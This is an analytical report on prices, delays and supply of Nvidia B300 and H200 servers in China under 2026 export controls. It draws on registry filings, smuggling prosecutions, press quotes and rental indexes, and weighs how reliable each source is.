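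Chinese companies use a credit registry run by the central bank to register equipment that they lease or pledge as security. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) examined dozens of these filings from companies linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026; the company denies wrongdoing.

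One of the linked companies, the server-rental firm Century Litong, financed as many as 512 servers through five leases between May and December 2024. The combined value listed in the leases was 1.42 billion yuan, or 2.77 million yuan (about $390,000) per server. One deal covered 128 servers, valued at up to $450,000 each, with a total of 1,024 GPUs. In another, an arm of the state-backed aerospace group AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million, or about $445,000 each.

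Reuters notes that the records don't show whether the chips were restricted. The registry lists the combined computing power of the first group of 128 servers as "989 PFLOPs", or 989 quadrillion operations per second. Divided among 1,024 GPUs, that is 966 trillion each, close to the 16-bit speed of an H100, H200 or H800 and about three times that of an A100. The H800 was once legal in China, so the figure is consistent with both legal and diverted chips.

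The declared values look high. Traders in Shenzhen were asking $23,000 to $30,000 for an H100 in September 2024, or $184,000 to $240,000 for eight. The average declared value of $390,000 is $345,000 without 13 percent VAT, at least $105,000 more than the chips alone would have cost. The other parts of a server may explain some of the difference, and if the servers held H200s, that would explain more. The borrower may also have set the values high, since a higher value can support more financing.

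If Century Litong paid $390,000 per server, it needed about $2.66 per GPU-hour to break even under the assumptions used for the B300. By March 2025, the H100 rent in China had fallen to $1.77, two thirds of that amount. Only a long lease signed when rents were near their peak would have covered the cost.

Registry values may also record the size of a debt rather than what the equipment would sell for. A later filing shows that a related company, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged 252 "AI computing modules" in April 2026 for a $70 million loan from Ping An Bank. Subtracting $200 million for the 512 servers from Reuters' total of $270 million for all the servers and modules leaves about $70 million for the modules, the same as the loan. A bank would normally want security worth more than it lends, so if the registered value is only the size of the debt, $278,000 per module is a minimum.

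*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a loan that can also serve as a minimum estimate of the hardware's value. A company called Shuoyao, which says its ties to Megaspeed are limited to ordinary commercial cooperation, borrowed $14 million against a rack of GB300s at a Shanghai data center. A standard GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, so if this one was complete and the lender had no other security, the loan came to $194,000 per GPU, or $1.56 million for eight. That would be nearly three times the American price of an eight-GPU B300 server. Part of that amount would be for the processors and fast connections built into the rack, which also make it more expensive in the United States.

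### Prices and quantities in US prosecutions

American prosecutors look for evidence of what defendants bought and where it went, so court records contain more about quantities than about prices in China. The largest case is against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, whose arrest prosecutors announced in March 2026. They accuse him of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and neither Supermicro nor its other executives are defendants in the case (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The Next Web cites his arrest as one cause of the rise in B300 prices that spring.

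The $2.5 billion figure can be used to estimate how much of a premium could be compensation for the risk of prison, but not what Chinese buyers paid. At an illustrative $300,000 per server, that sum would buy about 8,300 servers. If the organizers of a scheme that size wanted $50 million to accept the risk, the price of each server would rise by only $6,000, or 2 percent.

Fines could raise the premium further. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China, twice the value of the goods. A company with a one-in-ten chance of such a fine would want to add 20 percent to its price. Even a company certain to be fined would need to add only 200 percent, less than half the premium on a B300 server in late November 2026. The fine and the risk of prison together still leave a large part of that premium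 unexplained, which is further evidence of scarcity.

Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English of Atlanta ordered 750 servers for $170 million, an average wholesale price of about $227,000 each. They say that 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a license for China, and that he and two partners planned to route them through fake buyers in Thailand. The restricted servers could have averaged at most about $283,000 each, and only if the other 150 had cost nothing.

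Century Litong's average declared value of $390,000 the following year is 38 to 72 percent higher than these two figures. That is near the 50 percent markup reported for B200 servers in July 2025, but the comparison is weak because English's group dealt in A100s and A800s as well as H100s, which would lower its average price, and Century Litong's declared values may be too high.

The same group's messages suggest that traders earned much less on bulk orders than prices in Shenzhen's electronics markets implied. In June 2023, vendors there asked twice the usual price for an A100. At that markup, the $170 million order would have brought in another $170 million. Yet in March 2024 one of English's partners, Matthew Kelly, allegedly drafted a pitch to potential recruits that promised only "millions" in profit per order, even though he had reason to exaggerate. Perhaps Chinese middlemen kept most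 of the markup, or buyers of hundreds of servers paid far less per chip than someone buying two at a market stall. Kelly may also have had smaller orders in mind.

Prosecutors say one company's compliance controls stopped the order for 750 servers, which suggests that screening at the point of sale can stop a large purchase. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed, so neither attempt shows what a completed deal cost.

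In a Florida case, prosecutors say that defendants used a fake real estate company to send 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other shipments, one of 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s. If those were the only chips the group paid for and lost, it lost 50 out of 450, or 11 percent, and needed a premium of 12.5 percent to break even. If it also lost the supercomputers and each had eight GPUs, the loss was 130 out of 530, or 25 percent, and the break-even premium was 33 percent. (By value the losses were greater, because H100s and H200s cost more than A100s.)

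These percentages are probably too high for smugglers in general, because a group that never loses a shipment is less likely to end up in court. The dates are more informative. Sellers in China were offering A100s at only slight markups over foreign prices in September 2024, and this group allegedly began shipping them a month later. A slight markup was apparently enough to attract the group, which suggests they expected to lose few shipments and thought prison unlikely. But they may have agreed a higher price with a particular buyer.

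Researchers can't yet use court records to test the much larger premiums of late 2026. English allegedly placed his order in October 2023, and he surrendered to the authorities 29 months later, in March 2026. At that pace, a server order from November 2026 would lead to an arrest in the spring of 2029.

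## Waiting times, stock and cluster size

Quotes and contracts show what sellers asked and what companies paid for computing power. They don't record that a company waited six months for a server or never found one. Some effects of the controls therefore appear only as delays, shortages and clusters smaller than buyers wanted.

Availability can change while the price stays the same, even where no controls apply. Cloud companies seldom change their on-demand rates, according to SemiAnalysis, so when demand grows, the chips often run out before the rate rises. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, yet the composite H100 rent in the SemiAnalysis index was $2.82 an hour in January and $2.80 in March. One-year contract prices, however, rose sharply over the same two months.

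### Delivery times in China and elsewhere

Permitted buyers also had to wait for Nvidia's newest chips in 2026, often for longer than sellers in Shenzhen were promising:

| Buyer | Hardware | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, early August | B300 server | 8–12 weeks |
| Shenzhen, September | B300 server | 4–8 weeks |
| Permitted buyer, new order, November | B300 | 26–40 weeks |
| Permitted buyer, new order, November | GB300 | 14–26 weeks |
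| Permitted buyer, new order, November | RTX Pro cards | over 26 weeks |

The Shenzhen figures come from 财经杂志. The others come from 东方财富网's *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (2026), which forecasts that most orders signed in the previous two quarters will arrive in the second and third quarters of 2027.

The long waits apply only to new orders, as Stan notes, while a gray-market seller is usually passing on a server that someone else ordered months earlier, so the waits don't show that the gray market is faster. It is fairer to compare the gray market with ready-made servers outside China, which were easy to find by late November. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s after the remote access rule. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes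 a sudden excess of supply. In Shenzhen, by contrast, one reseller said that B300 servers had long been out of stock, both to buy and to rent.

In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online anywhere until August or September. A Chinese company would have had to wait even without export controls, so the controls can't account for its whole wait. By late November, the shortage of immediately available B300s was much more specific to China. It may become worldwide again, because Nvidia has indicated that supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027 (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*).

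Nobody seems to know how many servers are in stock in Shenzhen. 财经杂志 heard a rumor that 1,000 B300 servers were available immediately. A broker who went looking for them found 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another broker. When several brokers are chasing the same server, it can easily look like several servers. The best direct count is much smaller. Another broker visited three Hong Kong warehouses in September and saw at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and about a dozen H200 servers.

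Delays can also continue after a buyer finds a server. The same broker was there to help a customer buy four AMD servers, which US rules also restrict. The deal stalled first over who would pay part of the tax and then because his group could not transfer the money. A trading company eventually took it over. Quoted delivery times don't include these delays.

### The Chinese customs freeze on the H200

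US rules bar the B300 from China, and US enforcement reduced the smuggled supply. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* attributes the shortage in April to a smuggling crackdown and strong demand. Tom's Hardware reports that investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia then closed routes that traders had relied on. The H200 differs because, for most of 2026, the US government was willing to allow it into China but the Chinese government was not.

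In January, days after Washington approved exports of the H200, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip could not clear customs. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* (2026) quotes a person briefed on the matter who called it "basically a ban for now". The Azerbaijani news agency Report wrote in *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026) that makers of circuit boards and other parts for the chip had paused production.

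The two governments' positions changed several times over the year:

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Licensed H200s reaching the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until December 2025 | Barred exports | Did not bar imports | None |
| January to April 2026 | Allowed exports case by case | Blocked them at customs | None reported |
| May to July | Had approved ten Chinese buyers | Discussed limited quantities | Very few |
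| August to early November | Licensed exports | Issued some import licenses | About 10,000 each for several companies |

Until May, either government's restrictions would have been enough to delay a Chinese buyer, so the delay in those months can't sensibly be divided between them. From then on, the evidence increasingly points to Beijing. In mid-July the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described scrutiny in both capitals. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters' sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). If Kessler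 and Reuters' sources are both right, nearly all of those chips had arrived in under four months. They had already left the United States, so American licensing was no longer delaying them.

James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each Chinese company's American license covers up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside the mainland. The companies can't simply run those chips in Hong Kong because it doesn't have enough electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

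At the $2.68 per GPU-hour that one dealer charged Chinese customers in September, 600,000 H200s would earn about $1.2 billion a month. That is around a third of what China's entire computing rental market took in during an average month in early 2026. (Releasing them all at once would push rents down, so the actual revenue would be lower.)

The freeze also made the premium on the H200 harder to interpret. In January a gray-market H200 server cost about $330,000, 50 percent above Nvidia's official price in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, which implies an official price of $220,000. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $896,000, according to AsiaOne. That is 307 percent above the January official price. Even if memory costs had since raised the official price by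 45 percent, the premium would be 181 percent.

Because Washington was allowing exports of the H200, that premium on its own could make American controls on the chip look much more effective than they were. Controls still matter indirectly because they push B300 buyers toward the H200, and they may be part of the reason Beijing is reluctant to depend on American chips. But removing the remaining American restrictions on the H200 would do little to help a buyer whose chips are stuck in Hong Kong.

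### The cost of a six-month wait

Suppose a company needs 128 B300 servers, or 1,024 GPUs, for the next two years and expects the cluster to be worth $8 million a month. At $7.19 per GPU-hour, the late-November figure from the Liquid Compute index, the rent is $5.37 million a month. If the cluster arrives six months late, the company loses $8 million of value each month but saves the rent, so the delay costs it $2.63 million a month, or about $15.8 million in total.

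The company could instead have paid a higher rent to start immediately. The highest premium it would accept is:

**Equivalent premium = (months of delay ÷ months of need) × (monthly value ÷ monthly rent − 1)**

Here that is 6/24 × (8/5.37 − 1), or 12 percent, which adds 88 cents to each GPU-hour. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Equivalent premium |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The wait is three months | 6% |
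| The company needs the cluster for only one year | 24% |
| The cluster is worth $12 million a month | 31% |
| The cluster is worth $20 million a month | 68% |

The visible rental premium on a B300 in April was roughly 16 to 38 percent. A six-month wait could plausibly add a cost of about the same size. If the company also pays $1 million a month to researchers who have nothing to run, the cost of waiting, expressed as a rental premium, rises by almost 5 percentage points.

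The formula should use the value of the months lost at the beginning. Those months are probably the most valuable for a laboratory racing to release a model, because a model that would have led the field in June may be ordinary by December. A hospital analyzing old scans loses less by waiting.

Only the extra wait should be attributed to the controls. If a similar American company would have waited three months for the same cluster, the controls account for only three of the six months, and the 12 percent falls to 6 percent.

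Server prices give another estimate of what buyers will pay to avoid waiting. In early August, a B300 server available immediately cost at least 2.94 million yuan (about $439,000) more than one due in 8 to 12 weeks. That is $37,000 to $55,000 for each week saved, while renting eight B300s on demand from Nebius cost about $10,500 a week. Few companies can have valued the lost computing at four or five times its rent, so buyers must have paid much of the difference for protection against default by the seller.

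### Why 10,000 linked chips are hard to find

To train a large model, engineers divide the work among many GPUs, which must exchange results constantly. The chips therefore need very fast connections and normally have to be in the same data center or close by. Inference is less demanding, because a company can spread its users over many separate servers. Forty groups of 32 servers in forty cities have as many chips as one 10,000-GPU cluster and could run a popular chatbot, but they would be a poor replacement for the cluster in training.

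If the work divided perfectly, a training run of 20 million GPU-hours would take 12 weeks on 10,000 GPUs. It would take a little over two years on 1,024 GPUs and almost nine years on 256, the number in Moonshot AI's disputed rental deal. A company that needs to finish the run this year could not do so on those 256 GPUs (32 servers), even if the rental premium were modest.

The deals and offers on record vary widely in size:

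| Deal or offer | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's disputed rental, August 2026 | 256 |
| Largest single lease known from Century Litong, 2024 | 1,024 |
| All five Century Litong leases | up to 4,096 |
| One distributor's total B200 sales, mid-2025 | about 6,500–7,600 |
| Licensed H200s received by each of several Chinese companies | about 10,000 |
| Offshore Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, which Tencent partly rents | 15,000 |
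| GB300s that one buyer can reserve from February 2027 | 20,000 |
| Very large long-term contracts signed by AI laboratories | 24,000–48,000 |

The Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES reported that the distributor, Gate of the Era, sold several hundred eight-GPU servers for nearly $400 million. Dividing that total by the reported price per server gives the range in the table, though the servers may have gone to many customers. The Century Litong chips may not have been restricted.

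None of these deals put 10,000 restricted chips in one place inside China without a license. That is only weak evidence that no such cluster exists, because its owner would want to hide it. Wholesale supply isn't limited to a few servers at a time. A supplier told 财经杂志 that B300s arriving through what he called regular channels came in batches of at least 128 servers, and at least one large technology company thought it worth trying to buy thousands.

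Even so, a large order is much harder to fill than a small one. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs takes 1,250 servers, more than even the highest rumored figure for Shenzhen's entire stock. If the servers came in ten batches of 128, each with an independent 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all ten arriving on time would be only about 11 percent. At the September forward price of 10.3 million yuan per server, the buyer would have $1.9 billion tied up, and at 10 percent interest each month of waiting for the last batch would cost $16 million. The buyer would also need about 21 megawatts of power, based on the ratio SemiAnalysis uses for GB300 clusters.

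Screening also becomes stricter as orders grow. Taiwanese prosecutors say that larger purchases prompt the manufacturer to inspect the buyer's site, and a compliance department stopped Tommy Shad English's alleged order for 750 servers. Offshore, the remote access rule applies once a data center supplies Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 30 B300 servers. If the 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers that Downing reported applies to each site, a Chinese company that wants 10,000 linked chips has to find a data center with at least 20,400.

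Large clusters were scarce outside China too. For most of 2026, cloud companies committed almost all their new chips to five-year contracts with the biggest AI laboratories and cloud providers, according to SemiAnalysis data that 赵 cites. A small American laboratory therefore faced some of the same difficulty. In early December, however, a permitted buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s and expect to use them from February. There is no sign of a comparable offer inside China.

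### Substitutes, repairs and lost support

Companies that can't find the chip they want often use a worse one, and the rent for the worse chip doesn't include the extra cost of using it. Matching the 16-bit speed of 1,000 B300s takes about 7,200 A100s, or 900 servers. At 6.5 kilowatts each, those servers draw up to 5.9 megawatts, compared with roughly 2.1 for the newer chips. With electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference comes to about 34 cents per hour for each B300 replaced, or only about 5 percent of the American B300 rent. The larger expense probably comes from the performance lost when engineers have to divide a training run among seven times as many chips.

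Modified gaming cards are another substitute. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent Chinese repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. The extra memory lets a card hold a larger model for inference. But gaming cards lack the fast direct links that join the GPUs in an eight-GPU server, so they are a poor choice for large-scale training.

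Chinese companies can also buy weaker Nvidia cards legally. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards for over $35 billion, or about $11,700 each, according to AsiaOne. If the general lead time for RTX Pro cards applies, the companies will wait more than half a year for these cards too.

Huawei's chips are Beijing's preferred substitute, at least for inference. In June they could not fill the gap. Tom's Hardware reported that output of the Ascend 950PR was still limited and that Huawei's software trailed far behind CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI engineers use. Huawei's position had improved by December. 鉅亨網's *#GB300 新聞* reports that MiniMax's new M4 model, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, runs on the newer Ascend 950DT and generates 1,589 tokens (pieces of text) per second on each card. Moving to Huawei still takes engineers' time, which the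 premium on Nvidia servers doesn't reflect.

Buyers of diverted servers also go without manufacturer support, because Nvidia doesn't service restricted products in China, as Thubron also notes. They rely on independent workshops instead. Suppose a server breaks down once a year, and the repair takes 3 days with the manufacturer's support but 30 days without it. The owner loses another 27 days of rent, or 7.4 percent of the year, and has to charge about 8 percent more to make up for it.

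A tenant can avoid much of this risk if the owner guarantees that the servers will work. The Shenzhen research institute that rented H200s in 2025 was promised 99.5 percent availability, which allows less than four hours of downtime a month. The owner of a diverted B300 server would find it very hard to keep that promise without spare machines. Large clusters are even harder to maintain. If each GPU fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has five or six failures a day, and a single failure can interrupt a training run that uses the whole cluster.

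## How reliable the reported prices are

Many articles in 2026 gave a price for a B300 server in China, but only a few journalists seem to have asked a seller. The premium of 400 to 500 percent in late November is therefore based on a small number of quotes and an American price that Nvidia doesn't publish.

### Where the numbers come from

The April price of 7 million yuan comes from a single Reuters story by Pan and colleagues, who spoke to four anonymous people in the industry. Only two of them gave the American price of $550,000. The story's price of 4 million yuan for late 2025 appears to come from the same people. If so, the 2026 price rise is measured from a figure that a few traders recalled several months later.

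The Standard and others carried the story, and The Next Web rewrote it, presenting the $550,000 from two anonymous sources as a "US list price". The other B300 prices spread in the same way. In early November, Downing and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) both gave a figure of $2.8 million when covering Nvidia's 51 percent quota, so both probably relied on the same original report. The fullest account of the Washington Post's November prices outside the Post is *在深圳華強北市場 報價比美國高五倍* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily.

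| B300 price | Original report | Who gave the price | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million yuan (late 2025) and 7 million (April) | Reuters | Four anonymous industry sources | The Standard, The Next Web, Thubron |
| Over 8 million yuan (June) | Financial Times | Chip traders | Tom's Hardware, Thubron |
| Over 15 million yuan (September) and 17 million (October) | 财经杂志 | Several people in the trade | |
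| $2.8 million (early November) | Probably one report | Unclear | Downing, Udinmwen |
| $3 million to $3.4 million (late November) | Washington Post | Vendors in several Shenzhen malls | Sing Tao Daily, Ferreira, Stan |
| $3 million (early December) | South China Morning Post | Probably Shenzhen resellers | 方 |

The August quote of more than 12 million yuan brings the total to at most seven independent reports in a year, and usually only one or two cover any one month. Some of the reporters may have spoken to the same traders.

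The reports agree reasonably well where they overlap. A Shenzhen vendor named Wu told the Washington Post in November that a similar server had cost $2 million two months earlier. 财经杂志 had reported September quotes of more than 15 million yuan, or about $2.24 million, so Wu's figure is 11 percent lower. For April, the magazine gives a range of 5.5 to 7 million yuan, and Reuters' figure of 7 million is at the top of that range. At 5.5 million yuan, the April premium would have been 46 percent instead of more than 80 percent.

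Reporters tend to publish the top of a range. Rents in April were "as high as" 190,000 yuan, an A100 server cost "as much as" 600,000 and the latest B300 price is "up to" $3.4 million. Readers who treat these as typical prices will overestimate the premium, probably by tens of percent rather than a factor of two.

The units are also unreliable. Downing's headline gives $2.8 million as the price of a "rack", while Udinmwen's describes the same sum as a "chip markup". If $2.8 million bought a full 72-GPU rack, each GPU would cost about $39,000, well below the American price of nearly $69,000 per GPU in an eight-GPU server. If it were only the markup on a server, the full price would be about $3.35 million. It is most plausibly the full price of an eight-GPU server. DIGITIMES had also used "rack" for eight B200s in 2025, and reported a markup of 50 percent over "standard pricing" without defining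 that term.

### The Washington Post's visit to Shenzhen

In November 2026, a Washington Post reporter visited Huaqiangbei, the huge electronics market in Shenzhen. One vendor at first denied knowing where to buy advanced Nvidia chips, then phoned several suppliers and offered a server with eight B300s for 20 million yuan. Vendors in other malls quoted similar prices, between $3 million and $3.4 million.

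The reporter did not get to inspect a B300. According to Sing Tao Daily, vendors said the servers were in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and wanted a deposit before showing one to a buyer. One vendor sent photographs of sealed crates that supposedly contained B300s, but the Post could not confirm that the chips were genuine. Cheaper restricted chips were easier to find. Vendors openly displayed what looked like the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and said they had the RTX Pro 6000 in stock.

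The similar prices are weaker evidence than they seem, because the vendors may not have set them independently. If vendors in four malls phone the same two suppliers, their four quotes reflect only two suppliers' prices. The first vendor had to make calls before he could name a price, so he was evidently quoting someone else's.

Quotes for servers that don't exist could push the average either way. A speculator who hopes to find a server later may ask a high price to leave room for a profit, while someone who only wants the deposit has a reason to ask less than everyone else. One broker interviewed by 财经杂志 helped a company buy more than 8 million yuan of memory chips for future delivery, but the intermediary moved the money out of his Hong Kong account and fled abroad. The magazine also found fake buyers. One sent a forged record of large bank transactions, and another claimed to represent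 a fire-safety association and stopped replying when the broker asked for proof of funds.

The prices are also for small orders. Vendors described their customers as new start-ups, independent developers and foreign buyers. Joshua Woodard, who founded the Shenzhen supply-chain consultancy Sparrows, thought that a large AI developer could find a supplier through Huaqiangbei. Such a developer might not pay the price a vendor offers for one machine, however. The September contract for later delivery, at 10.3 million yuan per server, was 31 percent below the lowest spot quotes reported that month.

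### What an American server costs

The benchmark is the largest source of uncertainty in the premium. According to Sing Tao Daily, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, estimated that a comparable B300 server retails for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, and noted that Nvidia does not disclose the price. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, had put it at nearly $400,000 in June. Listings in the United States, on the other hand, have ranged from $770,000 to $1.2 million. The Post's quotes give very different premiums depending on which of these prices is right:

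| US price | Premium at $3 million | Premium at $3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | +650% | +750% |
| $500,000 | +500% | +580% |
| $600,000 | +400% | +467% |
| $770,000 | +290% | +342% |
| $1.2 million | +150% | +183% |

The $400,000 figure is probably out of date, because it predates much of the year's increase in memory costs. Which of the other figures to compare with the Chinese price depends on what that price is for. 财经杂志 calls $550,000 a factory price, which suggests that the buyer orders from the manufacturer and waits. A vendor in Huaqiangbei is offering one server immediately, so the closest American equivalent is a single server in stock at a reseller, which should cost more than one ordered from the factory.

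That is an argument for using the listings, but a listing gives only an asking price, and a reseller may leave an optimistic one online for months. The price may also cover extra storage, networking cards or several years of support. The upper figure of $1.2 million is more than twice the factory price, and it is hard to see why many Americans would have paid it in late November, when sellers were offering thousands of B300s that data centers serving Chinese customers no longer needed. The sale prices of those servers would be an excellent benchmark, but Stan reports the offers without giving prices. One of the people who described the surge, the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for this kind of equipment, benefits from the publicity.

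Some of the confusion comes from how reports word the markup. Ferreira describes the Shenzhen price as a "5x to 6x markup". Strictly, a fivefold markup means six times the original price, a premium of 500 percent, while a price five times the original is a premium of 400 percent. The Sing Tao Daily headline is similarly ambiguous in Chinese. It can mean either five times the American price or five times more than that price. The article itself gives a ratio of five to nearly seven, which matches the ratio calculated from the Post's quotes and the Brookings estimate.

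### Why two rental indexes differ by half

Two rental indexes gave prices for the B300 that differed by 51 percent in the last week of November, even though such indexes look more precise than server prices. Liquid Compute's index put the B300 at $7.19 per GPU-hour on November 24. Four days later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" price of $10.85, without naming the index or explaining what the price was implied from.

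SemiAnalysis publishes the general method for its own indexes, which shows how such a gap can arise. Every hour, it collects rental prices from large cloud companies, smaller GPU clouds, marketplaces and sites that compare providers. It reduces each provider's prices to one number, then averages these numbers, giving the large clouds more weight. It rejects prices that jump implausibly and replaces missing ones with the provider's last price for a limited time. For the H100 only, it also blends in surveys of what customers pay under contract.

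The weights alone can make a large difference. Suppose a large cloud charges $10 for a GPU and a small one charges $6. If the large cloud has a weight of 70 percent, the index is $8.80. If it has a weight of 30 percent, the index is $7.20. Both are averages of the same two prices. (SemiAnalysis does not publish its weights.)

This affects how the older Chinese rents compare as well. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 has usually been much higher than the price of a one-year contract, so the choice between them can turn a premium into a discount:

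| Chinese H100 rent | Against the composite index | Against one-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $4.28 at the peak, if in late 2023 | −35% ($6.62) | +30% to +62% ($2.65–3.30) |
| $1.77 in March 2025 | −51% ($3.60) | −16% to −2% ($1.80–2.10) |

The one-year price is the better comparison because the composite includes on-demand prices from large clouds, which few Chinese start-ups would have paid. Compared with the one-year price, the discount in March 2025 was small.

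It's unclear why the two B300 figures differ, because EconoTimes doesn't describe the method behind the higher one. Its other prices are also a reason for caution. It lists the H200 at $6.88 and the H100 at $2.95, or 2.3 times as much for the H200, while Nebius charged only about 17 percent more for the H200 in September. The H200 figure also rose 14.7 percent in a single week. An index based on very few H200 prices, or one that mixed on-demand and contract prices, could easily produce such numbers.

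方 presents the lower figure, $7.19, as an American rent, but Stan's account doesn't say where the GPUs are. Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 data center companies, and its chief executive, Ronit Jain, spoke mainly about providers in Asia that had lost Chinese customers. If the index includes those providers' prices, it partly measures the offshore market. Liquid Compute is also building an exchange for computing power, so it has a commercial interest in getting people to use its prices.

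A Chinese company that rented a B300 for $9 per GPU-hour would be paying 25 percent more than the first index and 17 percent less than the second. Until there is an agreed American benchmark for the B300, small differences between Chinese and American rents mean very little. For some purposes, Nebius' on-demand price of $9.50 is more useful than either index, because it is clear what the customer gets.

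### Tax, memory and unused hours

A Chinese server quote may or may not include the 13 percent VAT, and journalists rarely say which. The Post's highest price is 13 percent above its lowest. This may be a coincidence, or every vendor may have wanted the same amount before tax and only some included the tax in their quotes. The buyer and seller can also split the tax. In the sale of AMD servers that 财经杂志 followed, the seller was willing to cover only 10 of the 13 percentage points.

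Server configuration matters because memory became so expensive. The September contract describes its product as "B300 (3T)", which probably means 3 terabytes of ordinary memory. Most quotes give less detail. If the American server in a comparison has $50,000 less memory than the Chinese one, correcting for the difference reduces the late-2025 premium from 13 percent to about 2 percent, and the November premium on a $3.2 million server from 482 percent to 433 percent. Errors of this kind make the small premiums of 2025 nearly impossible to measure but don't change the finding that premiums were very large in late 2026.

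Rents are more sensitive to how much of the time the tenant uses the server. In April, a B300 server rented for $4.76 per GPU-hour at the exchange rate Reuters printed, 22 percent below Nebius' on-demand price. A tenant who used the server only 60 percent of the time would have paid $7.94 per GPU-hour of actual use, 30 percent above the Nebius price.

### Converting yuan into dollars

Press reports convert yuan to dollars at rates between about 6.7 and 7.3 yuan per dollar, often without saying which rate they used. The official rate on December 4, 2026 was 6.705, according to 新华网's *人民币市场汇价（12月4日）* (2026). A server that costs 22 million yuan comes to $3.28 million at that rate and $3.01 million at 7.3. The difference of about $267,000 is almost half the American price of the server, so the choice of exchange rate changes the calculated premium by nearly 50 percentage points.

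Some articles use more than one exchange rate. Thubron converts a card's earlier price of 50,000 yuan to $7,363 and its later price of 130,000 yuan to roughly $18,000, so the increase is 160 percent in yuan but only 144 percent in dollars. Tom's Hardware converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one place and $67,000 in another. The second conversion, like several others in the article, implies a rate of almost 9 yuan to the dollar. That is close to the rate for the British pound, so someone probably converted the prices to pounds and then labeled them as dollars.

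Rounding also affects the April premium. Reuters printed an exchange rate of 6.8302 yuan to the dollar but rounded 7 million yuan to $1 million. At the printed rate, the server cost $1.025 million, which raises the premium from 82 to 86 percent.

It is therefore best to convert the yuan price once, at the rate for that date. Using the official rate or the market rate makes little difference. On December 3 the official rate was 6.7052 and the market closed at 6.6593, according to Yicai, a difference of 0.7 percent. Yuan prices are also better for following changes over time, because the yuan rose against the dollar during 2026. The highest November quote was about 5.7 times the late-2025 price in yuan but 6 times in dollars.

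### Who gains from high or low figures

A trader with servers in stock benefits if buyers believe prices are high and rising. Wu told the Post that prices would keep going up if Washington and Nvidia restricted supply further, a claim that encourages buyers to buy now. But he also said very high prices would eventually reduce demand and hurt his business. Buyers have the opposite interest, but the reports quote far more sellers than buyers.

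Nvidia's interests are mixed. It told Reuters that enforcement is "rigorous and effective", and high gray-market prices support that claim because they suggest that smuggled servers are scarce. They also show how much Chinese companies would pay for chips that Nvidia would like to sell them legally. Gamers Nexus argues that Nvidia makes money on smuggled chips too, since someone first has to buy each one from it, but the markup in Shenzhen goes to intermediaries.

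Supporters of the controls can cite a high price as proof that enforcement works, or cite vendors openly offering B300s as proof that it needs more funding. Critics can use the same facts to argue that the controls enrich smugglers without stopping the trade. In the coverage from late November, for example, Ferreira and 方 both report prices of about $3 million or more, but Ferreira emphasizes how easy the servers are to find, while 方 reports that resellers had long been out of stock.

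Political interests therefore probably affect which facts people quote more than the prices. The sellers' interest is a bigger problem because sellers supply nearly all the numbers.

### A range for late 2026

A reasonable estimate of the premium in late November starts with an asking price of 21.4 million yuan, the middle of the Post's range. Assume that the buyer bargains the price down by 5 percent and that the quote includes VAT. Without the tax, the server costs about 18 million yuan, or $2.68 million at 6.705 yuan to the dollar. Compared with an American price of $600,000, that is a premium of 347 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

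| Change | Premium |
|---|---|
| None | +347% |
| US price is $500,000 | +437% |
| US price is $770,000 | +248% |
| US price is $1.2 million | +124% |
| Quote excludes VAT | +405% |
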